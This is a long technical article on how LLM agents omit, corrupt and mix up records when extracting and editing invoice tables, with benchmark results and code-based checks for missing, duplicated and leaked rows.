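The last result is less serious than it sounds, because in 20 of the 42 attempts the fault was a stray comma, which a more tolerant program would accept. Another 19 returned nothing. Across all documents, only 9 of the 103 failures were responses that broke off in the middle.

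Providers offer a mode meant to prevent such faults by blocking any token that would break the required format. When Ferguson and colleagues switched it on, valid outputs fell from 107 to 77, mostly because every provider rejected the definition of the résumé fields as too complex.

Failures like these are at least visible, since a program can't load the output. A valid table that stops early is harder to notice. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, an unrelated test with the same name, measured this on 370 business documents. The results are F1 scores:

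| System | Up to 10 pages | Over 50 pages | Tables over 1,000 rows | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, one call | 87.9% | 27.9% | 1.5% | at most 1¢ |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, one call | 77.4% | 35.8% | 7.2% | at most 1¢ |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 16.2¢ |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7% | 78.9% | 78.9% | 27.8¢ |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6% | 94.4% | 95.9% | 8.1¢ |

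A response that stopped halfway through a table but had every value right would have an F1 score of 67%, so scores below 10% mean that the single-call models returned only a small fraction of the rows. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues found that these systems dropped whole records, rather than misreading them, because they could not work through a long document in stages. The coding agents could go back to the document, write a program to read the table and check the result.

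Zhang and Lyjak work for LlamaIndex, the company that sells LlamaExtract, so LlamaExtract's first place deserves some caution. The contrast between single calls and coding agents doesn't depend on that ranking. For the longest lists, Zhang and Lyjak generated the documents from known records, so the correct answers are known exactly.

Even so, an F1 score of 88% on a table of more than 1,000 rows isn't good enough for paying invoices, because someone still has to find and fix dozens or hundreds of rows.

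### Damage from repeated edits

Users usually ask for changes to a finished table. The accounts department might ask the agent to split it by supplier, convert the amounts to euros and merge everything back in date order. During each edit, the model can lose or change a value that was right before.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much of a document survives a series of edits by LLMs. Their test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments across 52 fields, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation. Each environment has real documents and five to ten possible edits.

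Normally, someone would have to write out the correct result of every edit. Laban and colleagues avoid this by using only edits that can be reversed. In one environment, the document is the accounting ledger of a non-profit organisation:

1. The model splits the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order.
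3. A program compares the result with the original. A perfect model would have restored it completely.

The comparison is based on meaning rather than wording. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers the score considerably. Ten such round trips make 20 interactions, and each starts from the document the previous one produced.

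Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. By the end, the average model had lost half of the original content, and the three best had lost 25% on average. The scores show how much of the original remained:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
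| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

A short trial can mislead. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two interactions, but GPT-5 finished 16 points behind.

Results also varied widely between fields. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it keeps at least 98% of the content after 20 interactions. For Python code, 17 of the 19 models met that standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. The models generally did better on repetitive, structured files than on ordinary prose, so they may do relatively well on tables of invoices.

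### A few large errors, not many small ones

A loss of 25% over 20 interactions could come from small, steady losses. If each interaction destroyed the same share r of what was left in the table, then (1 − r)^20 = 0.75, which gives r ≈ 1.4%. In that case, a user could estimate the total damage by checking any one edit.

A constant rate of loss doesn't fit the data. It would leave 87% of the content after ten interactions, but the three best models averaged 82%. The fit is worse over longer series. In a separate run of 100 interactions, GPT-5.4 had 72.9% of the content left after the first 20. At that rate it would have ended with about 21%, but it kept 58.7%.

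Individual runs differed widely from the average. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points. These failures caused 81% to 86% of the three best models' losses. They occurred in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 50% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 55% of GPT-5.4's. Dividing the average loss from critical failures by these shares gives about 50 points per affected run. Smaller losses totalled three to six points per run.

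When a user delegates 20 edits to one of these models, the document comes back nearly intact in roughly half the cases and badly damaged in the other half, so losing 25% of the content is not the usual result. Checking one edit is unlikely to reveal which outcome the user will get. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 6.5% of runs had a critical failure in the first round trip.

Deletion also accounts for a smaller share of the damage done by stronger models. For 38 of the fields, Laban and colleagues counted elements such as ledger entries before and after each series. They attributed any fall in the count to deletion and the rest of the loss to corruption. Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for the two weakest models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Counting rows would therefore reveal much of the damage a weak model does to a table but miss most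 of the damage from a strong one. The method may understate deletion, since invented entries can offset deleted ones.

### Tools, document size and irrelevant files

In most of the DELEGATE-52 runs, the model rewrote the document directly. Laban and colleagues also gave four GPT models a simple harness that could read files, write files and run code. All four did worse with it, even though tools should make editing safer by letting an agent change only the parts that need changing. GPT-5.4 ended with 68.3% of the content instead of 71.5%, and the four models lost about six points more on average.

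These tasks differed from the long-table tasks, on which coding agents far outperformed single calls, so the two sets of results may not conflict. Laban and colleagues excluded edits that a short program could do alone, such as sorting a spreadsheet. The models therefore often wrote the new files out themselves, even when they could run code, and the tool calls gave them two to five times as much input to process. Tools should help more with an invoice table, because much of that work is sorting, merging and converting, which a program can do without the model retyping the amounts.

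Laban and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 preserved a smaller share of larger documents. They tested documents of different sizes from five domains, using the same edits throughout. After 20 interactions, 91.4% of a 1,000-token document remained, but only 59.9% of a 10,000-token one. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the share remaining by about 0.7 percentage points after two interactions and 3.6 after 20. A table of 1,000 invoices with six fields each would be several times larger than the largest document in this test.

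Irrelevant files also increased the loss of content. Each environment normally included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the edits didn't need, such as the organisation's expense policy. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 kept 71.5% of the content with these documents present and 77.8% without them. The difference was only 0.4 percentage points after two interactions, so a brief test would have missed most of the effect.

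Repeating the same edit did much less damage than varying it. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% of the content when all ten round trips used one pair of instructions, but 66.9% when they rotated through several. This doesn't show that bulk jobs are safer, because they apply one operation to a different invoice each time, whereas the model in this test kept reworking the same document.

### How far the 25% figure applies

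A round trip can't show which of its two steps caused the damage. It could also make a model look better than it is, since a partly completed edit is easier to undo. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge 12,409 individual steps and found that the models had at least partly followed the instruction in 93.8% of them, including 16.7% where they had followed it only partly. Low scores therefore mostly reflect failed attempts rather than refusals, and the true losses may be somewhat larger than the scores suggest.

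On the other hand, the test could overstate the damage in ordinary use, because nobody looks at the document between edits and no program compares it with the previous version. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and says that its simple harness doesn't represent commercial products. It adds that these products can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialised tools. That is plausible, but Microsoft Research gives no figures for how much these measures help.

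The accumulation of errors is also partly avoidable. In DELEGATE-52, each edit starts only from the previous result. A company that keeps its invoices can instead have the agent rebuild the table from the original files, or apply each change to a saved copy that someone has already checked. Rebuilding can introduce new extraction errors, but it prevents old ones from accumulating.

Newer models probably lose less. The score after 20 interactions rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which was released 16 months later, in March 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. The 25% figure is for the best models of early 2026 working without checks, so it shouldn't be quoted as the current rate.

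## How one record's data ends up in another's

When data leaks between records, a wrong value in the invoice table may be the correct value from another file. For example, the row for invoice 0415 may contain the date of invoice 0414.

People also use the word "leakage" for two problems that don't involve an agent mixing up the files it is working on. One is test questions getting into a model's training data and inflating its scores. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes problems from a mathematics test that had entered the training data in Chinese translation. The other is a fault at a provider that exposes its customers' data. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports such a case at the AI service 302.ai, where the exposed files included private chats and business documents.

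### Similar records in one context window

When a model writes the date for invoice 0415, it draws on the rest of its context through a mechanism called attention. A model has many attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token i a score s_i for how relevant it seems, and turns the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

An attention head combines information from all the tokens in proportion to their weights, which are all above zero and add up to 1. The formula doesn't mark where one invoice ends and the next begins. *Learning to Forget* (2026) points out that the standard design uses every stored token in every attention step and has no mechanism for excluding any. A model can keep records apart only by learned cues, such as file names, headings and position.

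Values of the right type compete for a model's attention. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examined answer-searching attention heads in five small open models. Those heads mostly gave little attention to unrelated text, but they attended strongly to a word of the expected type even when the sentence around it didn't match the question. In a batch of 20 invoices, every date is a candidate for the date field. If invoice 0415 has no date, all the candidates belong to other invoices, and the instruction to leave missing fields blank has to outweigh them.

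More records mean more competitors. Suppose each rival date has a 0.1% chance of outscoring the right one. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^19, or 1.9%, in a batch of 20, and about 26% in a batch of 300. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the right value's lead must grow in proportion to √(log N) to keep accuracy steady with N competitors. The proof assumes a single attention head and independent random scores, which real models don't have, so the formula explains a tendency but can't predict an error rate.

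They also tested the idea by giving models 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and asking for one value from one of them. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were always right when the other records were unrelated text or described different attributes. When all 300 records had the same format, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 22.2 points. Models may also make more mistakes on invoices printed from one template, since those share a format. Similar names did less harm, and Claude Sonnet 4 was right every time when the other people in the records shared the target's surname.

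In a separate test of where wrong answers came from, Ghaffari and colleagues had GPT-4o look for one fact in a long passage that also contained similar sentences with other values. It gave six wrong answers in 40 trials, and all six were values from the other sentences.

These models are old, but newer ones still have some trouble telling similar items apart. One test hides eight near-identical items, such as poems on the same topic, in a long text and asks the model for a particular one, say the fourth. CodingFleet lists GPT-5.5's score as 98.1% in texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 83.1% in texts of 64,000 to 128,000. Invoices should be easier to tell apart, because an invoice number identifies an item more clearly than "the fourth" does.

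### What models confuse when values pile up

Psychologists use the term "proactive interference" for earlier learning that makes it harder to recall something newer. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested language models for it. Each of 46 labels, such as "visual art" and "tools", received between 3 and 400 values in a mixed stream, and the model then had to state the latest value for every label.

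Accuracy fell by about the same number of points each time the number of updates doubled. It also fell when Wang and Sun kept the input length constant, so length was not the only cause. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the same label. Telling the model to disregard the earlier values barely helped.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) reports a similar test on more models and sorts 9,753 errors by type. The model gave an older value for the right label in 56.1% of them, no value in 42.5%, and a value from a different label in only 0.7%.

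That last figure doesn't carry over to invoices, because each label in the test had its own kind of value, and "hammer" is an unlikely answer to a question about visual art. Invoices use the same labels in every file, so taking a date from a neighbouring invoice is more like the most common mistake in the test, which was giving an older value of the same label. On the other hand, every invoice has its own number, while only their order distinguished the values in the test. The test shows which mistakes to expect, but not how often they would occur with invoices.

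Models also differ greatly in how well they resist this kind of interference. On Chattaraj and Raj's resistance scale, which has a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 22 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170.

### Earlier answers as examples

A model that has already filled in 19 rows has 19 worked examples in its context, which often help. Kukreja and colleagues illustrate this with the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is". Putting "The capital of France is Paris" in front of it raised the model's raw score for "Berlin" by 1.8, which multiplies the odds of "Berlin" by about six against any word whose score stays the same. Putting "Computers are useful" there instead lowered the score by 1.1, which cuts those odds to a third.

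Earlier records can mislead the model when a new record breaks their pattern. If 19 invoices charge 20% tax and the next charges none, the model becomes more likely to answer 20% for that one too. The wrong value then comes from the run of earlier invoices rather than from any one of them. Mistakes can spread in the same way. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) cites earlier work in which errors in a model's own history made later errors more likely. The effect disappeared when the model reasoned before answering.

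### Values that a long session carries forward

An agent that reads invoices one after another also carries information forward in its notes, scripts and saved files. Serval tested how long a carried value can persist by giving a small open model, Qwen3-8B, 400 records one at a time. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and copy a random token. Partway through, Serval raised the count in one of the model's past answers by ten. In all 20 runs, the model's count was still ten too high 16 to 20 records later. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, the count was correct again within two records in all 20 runs.

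The parts of the answer that depended only on the current record were much more accurate. In the ordinary runs, the code or the sum was wrong less than 1% of the time. Inserting irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in every run but had no clear effect on the codes and sums. If this holds for larger models, a running total or a remembered supplier is more likely to be wrong in a long session than a value the agent has just read.

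As records accumulated, the model did become more likely to mistake a new record for one it had already seen. It made this error on 1 of 3,860 new records in the first half of the session and 39 of 3,740 in the second. An agent that skips duplicate invoices could skip new ones by mistake this way.

Compaction can also mix up records, because a summary might keep "payment is due in 30 days" but lose the name of the supplier it applied to. Some agents also save notes between sessions in a memory system, which uses a model to determine whether new information should replace an old note. *StaleBench* (2026) tested one such system, Mem0, with two models. With the smaller model, the notes it returned contradicted one another 65.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% with the larger one. The smaller model had put new labels on old notes without rewriting their text. The test covered outdated facts,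 not facts about the wrong person, but an agent could mislabel a client's note in the same way.

An agent that writes a script can cause leakage without any model reading the wrong text. This Python loop looks harmless:

```
for path in files:
    text = read(path)
    match = re.search(r"Tax: (\S+)", text)
    if match:
        tax = match.group(1)
    rows.append((path, tax))
```

If an invoice has no line that starts with "Tax:", the script doesn't change the variable `tax`, which still holds the previous invoice's amount. The script then writes that amount into the new row. Running the script again gives the same result. Setting `tax` to an empty value before the script reads each invoice fixes the error.

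Subagents that work in parallel can overwrite each other's files. Suppose two of them use the same name for a temporary file:

1. Subagent A extracts the text of invoice 0101 to "current.txt".
2. Subagent B extracts the text of invoice 0151 to "current.txt", replacing A's text.
3. Subagent A reads the file and enters the values of invoice 0151 in the row for invoice 0101.

Programmers call this a race condition. It depends on timing, so it may not occur in a small trial. If the subagents share the results file instead, one may overwrite the other's new rows with an old copy, which causes omissions rather than leakage. Giving each subagent its own folder prevents both problems.

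### Text from another document

*ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026) comes closest to measuring how text from unrelated documents affects an extraction job. The task was to read 31 reports on cyberattacks and list the attackers' techniques, using a standard catalogue. Jin and Shin then repeated the test with unmarked sentences from unrelated reports mixed in. ARBITRA is also the name of their system, in which three specially trained models propose techniques and debate the disputed ones.

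| System | Precision, clean | Precision, mixed | Recall, clean | Recall, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.5% | 27.8% | 56.1% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.1% | 28.6% | 51.0% | 44.6% |
| ARBITRA | 72.2% | 65.7% | 63.5% | 55.1% |

GPT-5.5 lost 17.0% of its precision and ARBITRA 9.0%. These are relative losses, of 5.7 and 6.5 percentage points. Part of each loss comes from missing more of the correct techniques, since precision also falls when a system finds fewer right answers. The table allows a rough estimate of the wrong answers alone. For every 100 techniques in the answer key, GPT-5.5's wrong answers rose from about 111 to 131, and ARBITRA's from about 24 to 29. That is an increase of about 18% for both. ARBITRA ended up with far fewer wrong answers mainly because it had far fewer to begin with. (The published figures are averages over reports, so these numbers are approximate.)

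The 17% figure is not a rate of leakage between files, because the models had no sign that a sentence came from another report. In a batch of invoices, each file normally begins with its name. The experiment is more like a scanned PDF with a stray page from another supplier. The results also don't show how many of the extra wrong answers came from the inserted sentences.

*Grounded Optimization* (Indukuri and Agrawal, 2026) did not measure leakage between records, although its results look like direct evidence of it. Indukuri and Agrawal had three models rewrite 25 invented résumés to suit job adverts. A program flagged any past job whose new description named a cloud provider that the original did not. With GPT-4o-mini, these cases made up 106 of the 134 detected errors. In one case, a job that had used Amazon's cloud services was rewritten to say it had used Microsoft's.

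Indukuri and Agrawal trace such terms to the adverts, which they had written to provoke errors. Their program compared each job only with its own original, so it couldn't identify where a new term came from. A term could also have moved over from another job on the same résumé. The result still shows that a second document in the prompt can change a record. With GPT-4.1-nano, adding rules against inventing or altering facts cut the detected errors from 62 to none, but that was the only model on which they tested the rules by themselves.

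### Context that helps

Extra context can also help. In *A Symbolic-Neural Framework for Context-Aware Evidence Extraction from Mobile SQLite Databases*, Khatiwala, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 extract phone numbers, times, messages and other evidence from 30,418 database rows copied from phones. The model received each row in a separate call, once as bare values and once with the names of its database, table and columns. Adding those names raised the F1 score from 72.8% to 96.7%. These scores exclude the extraction of app names, which are easy to read from the file path.

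The added context gained 6,311 correct items and lost 240, or about 26 gained for each one lost. Khatiwala and colleagues report a ratio of 66 to one, but they include app names in the gains and not in the losses.

Jin and Shin's experiment differs because its extra text was column labels, which explain values already in the record. For example, the label "timestamp" identifies 1683895200000 as a time. The model found 94.6% of the timestamps with labels and 42.6% without them. Sentences from another report don't explain the current one, and they add more possible answers. In the phone experiment, no call to the model contained a second record, so one row's values couldn't leak into another through the context window.

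Even so, some of the added context ended up in the output. On 317 rows, the model reported "iOS 17", the label for the phone's operating system, as an app. All but two of those rows came from a nearly empty database, which fits the idea that a model tends to fill a blank field with a plausible value from nearby. For invoices, it makes sense to give the model the file's own name and a definition of each field, but no other invoice.

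### Measuring leakage with markers

There is no published rate for leakage between records when people use agents for ordinary bulk jobs. The experiments above measure neighbouring problems, mostly with one question per prompt or with deliberately mixed text. Anyone who needs a rate for their own files has to measure it, which takes a folder of test invoices and a short program:

1. Make 200 test invoices and put a different code in each. The codes should all have the same format and look like ordinary order numbers.
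2. In 100 of the invoices, label the code "Purchase order". In the other 100, label it "Warehouse code" and leave out the purchase order.
3. Ask the agent for the purchase order along with the usual six fields, and tell it to leave missing values blank.
4. Run the job with each file in its own session, then in batches of 20, then in batches after shuffling the files. Start each run in a clean folder with no saved memory.
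5. Have a program look up every code in the output and count the rows that contain a code from another file.

The invoices without a purchase order matter most, because the agent could fill the blank field with a value from a neighbouring invoice. If it enters the invoice's own warehouse code there, it has chosen the wrong field, but no data has leaked from another invoice. The codes shouldn't stand out, because a model may mix up unusual strings less easily than ordinary dates or amounts.

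The pattern of misplaced codes suggests the cause:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| A neighbour's code fills a blank field, and the rest of the row is right | Competition within the context window, or a reused variable in a script |
| Every row after a certain point has the next file's code | A skipped answer that shifted the rows |
| One code appears in many rows | A reused variable, a saved note or a copied example |
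| Codes move between files handled by different subagents | A shared temporary file |
| Codes from other files appear even when each file has its own session | Leftover files or saved memory |

Shuffling the files and running them again can show whether a wrong code comes from a neighboring file or a similar one. If the agent takes the code from whichever file came just before, the code will come from a different file after the shuffle. If the agent keeps mixing up codes between invoices from the same supplier, wherever they are in the order, their similarity is the more likely cause.

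A small test that finds no leaks is weak evidence that leaks are rare. If none of n rows contains a foreign code, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 rows and 0.3% for 1,000. This rule assumes that leaks are independent, but a faulty script or a shifted batch affects many rows at once, so each run is worth repeating several times.

Serval's records are a partial precedent because each contained a random token for the model to copy. Serval used the tokens to check that the model was still reading the current record, but not to look for tokens in the wrong rows.

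Markers reveal only copied text. If the agent also assigns each invoice to an expense category, other invoices in the batch could change that category without any text being copied. Comparing the categories from single-file runs with those from batches can detect this. Each invoice needs at least two single-file runs, because its category may vary somewhat between identical runs.

### Why leaked values go unnoticed, and what they disclose

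A leaked value is a real value in the right format. If the date of invoice 0414 is entered for invoice 0415, it is a valid date and probably close to the correct one. If the net amount, tax and total all come from the same neighbouring invoice, they add up. These values therefore pass checks on formats and sums, and only a comparison with the correct invoice reveals the error.

A model that works from the finished table may not catch a leaked value either. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 answered questions about extracted text containing false values. None flagged a spreadsheet total that was a thousand times too high. The prompts didn't include an instruction to look for errors, but a leaked value is usually far more plausible than that total. Comparing two models' tables may not help if both processed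 the same batches in the same order, because each would have the same neighbour's date near the blank field and could copy it.

Leakage between invoices usually causes a wrong payment or a correction in the accounts, but leakage between patient or client records can also disclose confidential information. Suppose an agent drafting letters for a clinic puts one patient's epilepsy diagnosis into another's letter. The second patient now has a false diagnosis on record, and if the letter also includes the first patient's name or date of birth, it reveals that patient's condition to a stranger. The clinic can correct the record but can't undo the disclosure. A leakage rate of just 0.1% would produce about ten such letters in 10,000, and a test on 200 files would probably miss the problem.

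Khatiwala and colleagues recommend that investigators run the model on their own computers, so that evidence never leaves their control. This protects against a provider's fault like the one at 302.ai, but a local model can mix up two patients as easily as a remote one. They also suggest replacing identifying details with pseudonyms, which would help more. If every patient's name becomes a unique code, a program can search each letter for codes that don't belong there before it puts the names back. The program would still miss a diagnosis that leaks into another patient's letter without its code.

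## Checks that need no second model

Ordinary code can find most missing, duplicated and leaked rows. This works best when a program controls the whole invoice job, including which files to open and when to stop, and calls the model only to read each invoice.

### Listing the files first

Before the first model call, a script lists every file and gives each one an identifier, such as its file name. It also records each file's hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if even one character does. Two files with the same hash are exact copies, so the script can flag an invoice that someone saved twice. It can't catch a paper invoice that someone scanned twice this way, because the two scans have different hashes. The script should also extract the text and flag files that yield almost none, because a scanned page may contain only an image.

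The list keeps invoices from going unread when a search tool stops at 100 names. It doesn't help with files the script missed, for example because the script looked for ".pdf" and the scanner had saved ".tiff". Every later check relies on this list, so it is worth comparing its length with an outside figure, such as the number of invoices logged on arrival.

A model may not notice that items are missing from a list. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested models on 24 faults involving gaps. Given only the texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each caught 23, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 17. When the models also received a damaged record presented as authoritative, Gemini caught one and the other two caught 9 each.

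Some published templates rely on the model to list the items to process. GitHub's *BatchOps*, a guide to running AI over many work items, recommends parallel workers for jobs of more than 500 items. But in its example, each worker lists at most 500 open issues and keeps those in its own share. With 800 open issues, 300 might never reach any worker. The final report adds up the counts from the batches, so it wouldn't show those 300 as failed or skipped.

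### One call and one fixed form per file

The program then sends each invoice to the model in a separate call. Because the program puts the invoice's text into the prompt, the model can't skip the file, and values can't leak from other invoices because none are in the context window. The model can still overlook something within the file.

The program has a record of which file it sent, so it can attach the identifier to the answer itself. *DocETL* (Shankar, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) describes a document-processing system whose "map" operation works this way, sending one document per call and adding the answers to that document's existing record. Asking the model to return the identifier as well provides a check on the program, because the two identifiers won't match if a bug files the answer for invoice 0415 under 0414.

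In *Croissant Tasks*, Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reproduce published tests. On one with 3,278 questions, the first full run had an F1 score of 71.3%. The score rose to 96.1% when they repeated the run in chunks of 80 rows, checked the number of rows and the order of the identifiers, and reran selected chunks. With a different set of prompts, it rose from 58.6% to 91.6%. They introduced the chunks and the checks together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

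Each answer must also fit a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value allowed in each. The invoice schema requires all six fields, and each must contain either a value or "not found". If the schema allowed blanks, an empty tax field could mean that the invoice states no tax or that the model skipped the field. If it required a number, the model would have to invent one whenever the invoice had none.

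The schema catches skipped fields and impossible values, such as a date of 31 February. It misses a wrong but valid date and a false "not found". Code can catch some false "not found" entries by searching those files for words like "tax" or "VAT" and flagging the row if it finds any.

DocETL also lets users write their own rules in Python. When an answer breaks a rule, the system retries with information about the failure. A rule for invoices might require the net amount plus tax to equal the total. Retries can do harm if the rule is wrong. For example, a rule that every total must be positive would reject a correct answer for a credit note, and the retry would push the model towards a wrong answer that passes. The program should keep rejected answers so that someone can investigate a rule that rejects many.

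### Comparing identifiers in and out

Once the answers are in, code compares their identifiers with the file list:

```
expected = identifiers from the file list
rows     = all rows returned so far

repeat up to 3 times:
    missing    = identifiers in expected that have no row
    duplicated = identifiers that have more than one row
    unknown    = identifiers in rows that are not in expected
    if all three are empty: stop
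    log all three
    delete every row whose identifier is duplicated or unknown
    for each identifier in missing or duplicated:
        call the model on that file again
        if the answer fits the schema: add it to rows

report as failed every identifier in expected that still has no row
```

Suppose the first run omitted invoices 0102, 0517 and 0860, returned 0416 twice, and swapped the values of 0414 and 0415. The table has 998 rows, so a row count suggests that two invoices are missing. The loop finds 997 distinct identifiers and identifies the three missing invoices and the duplicate. It deletes both copies of 0416, since they may differ and code can't determine which is right, and makes four new calls. If 0860 is a damaged PDF that fails every time, the job ends with 999 rows and one recorded failure for a person to handle.

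The loop doesn't catch the swap. Both identifiers appear exactly once, and each row fits the schema and adds up. The program needs a quotation from the invoice to catch it:

| Check | Three missing | One duplicated | Two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rows | Shows a gap of two | Misses it | Misses it |
| Schema and sums within each row | Misses them | Misses it | Misses it |
| Identifiers | Finds all three | Finds it | Misses it |
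| Quotations | Misses them | Misses it | Finds it |

### Quotations and hashes

The prompt requires a short quotation with every value, such as "Total due 1,480.00". Code then searches for the quotation only in that invoice's file. If the model swaps the values for invoices 0414 and 0415, the row for 0414 has quotations from 0415, and the code won't find the other invoice's number in the file for 0414. Searching the whole folder would miss the leak, because a leaked value is always in one of its files.

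Code should also check that the value appears in its quotation. This catches errors such as a total of 1,840.00 in the table when the quotation has 1,480.00. The comparison has to ignore differences in spacing, line breaks and number formats, or it will reject correct answers. The quotation should include the label as well as the value, since "20" alone appears in almost any invoice.

A genuine quotation can still support a wrong answer. The model may quote the delivery date and enter it as the invoice date. If the text extraction misread a 3 as an 8, the quotation will match the misread text. No single quotation can support a tax amount that the model calculated from several lines, and no quotation can support an answer of "not found". A second, independent reading might catch some of these errors.

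At the end of the job, the program hashes the source files again. A changed hash identifies an invoice that the agent altered, perhaps by saving extracted text over the original. Hashes can also protect a finished table during later edits. If the accounts department asks for changes to one supplier's rows, code can hash all the other rows before and after the edit and reject it if any hash differs. Laban and colleagues found that a few large errors caused most of the damage from repeated edits, and this check would catch any outside that supplier's rows. Hashes don't show whether the agent read a file or made the requested changes correctly.

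### Why matching totals prove little

The row count can be right even when most of the items are missing. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports such a case in TheAgentCompany, a published test of agents on office tasks. One task starts with a file of five users, two of whom have invalid passwords, and asks for correct records for all five. The automatic check counts the rows that match a stored username and password, and accepts the file if there are exactly five.

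Five copies of one valid row pass this check, although four users are missing. Xiao and Cai constructed the example, so it shows a flaw in the check but doesn't show how often agents produce such files. The file is also worth only two of the task's four points. Comparing the set of users in the file with the set of users on the team would fix the flaw.

Adding up the invoice amounts is a somewhat better check if the company knows the correct total for all 1,000 from another source. A single wrong amount makes the sum differ from that total, but two swapped amounts or two errors that cancel out don't.

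Accuracy figures can hide omissions too. Xiao and Cai found that the official scorer for another test, ConditionalQA, left unanswered questions out of the average. A file with 284 correct answers and one missing scored 100%, but filling the gap with a wrong answer lowered the score to 284 out of 285. When they rescored three models' answers with every question counted, the model that had come first on its submitted answers came last. A company makes the same mistake if it estimates its error rate only from the rows in the output.

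### Why asking the model is weak

A user could ask the agent whether it missed anything. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested an easy version of this question. It gave 14 models two copies of a poem, a list of numbers or a set of code changes, with about a tenth of the lines missing from the second copy, and asked them to list the missing lines. The pairs averaged only 5,000 tokens, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2%. When the task was instead to find lines inserted into poems and code changes, the three models tested scored at least 86%.

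Their explanation is that attention can pick out a line that is present, but a missing line leaves nothing to attend to. Marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score from 66.9% to 83.3%, which supports the idea. But the model still scored only 64.9% on code changes with every gap marked, so this isn't the whole explanation. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for a job with three gaps in 1,000 items.

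The AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists only the original models, but Benjelloun and colleagues ran 3,278 questions from the test on the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. In the final runs, the model scored 98.6% on poems, 100% on numbers, and either 23.4% or 44.7% on code changes, depending on the prompts. On code changes, it found over 92% of the missing lines, but it listed an average of 26 or 13 lines per question when only about four were missing.

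These scores show that a model can now find gaps in simple texts almost perfectly. The chunks, checks and reruns probably explain part of this result, since the same model scored far lower overall in the first run. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve all of these tasks, so there is little reason to use a model for them.

An agent checking its own extraction has a harder task, because it must compare a long document with a short summary of it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical notes. A model read the transcript of a consultation and judged a note about it, either a flawed version or a correct one. When the flaw was added or altered content, the model rated the correct version above the flawed one 79% to 94% of the time, depending on how the task was set up. When the flaw was a missing fact, it did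 so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

Rewording the question, asking eight times and having a program optimise the prompt did not produce a usable detector. Listing the facts in the transcript first and then checking whether each one was in the note helped. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt that combined the two steps caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, but still missed most of the notes with omissions. The models that did poorly on the open question answered without reasoning first, so models that reason may do better.

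Asking a model what is missing can also add errors. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models that reviewed complete lists of acceptable answers still proposed about 1.1 additions per list. When two entries were missing, the models found them only 10% to 15% of the time. An agent that reviewed an invoice table in this way might invent rows. Newer models still have trouble noticing what is absent from images. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol recognised the absence in only 46.9% of the images where an essential part wasn't visible.

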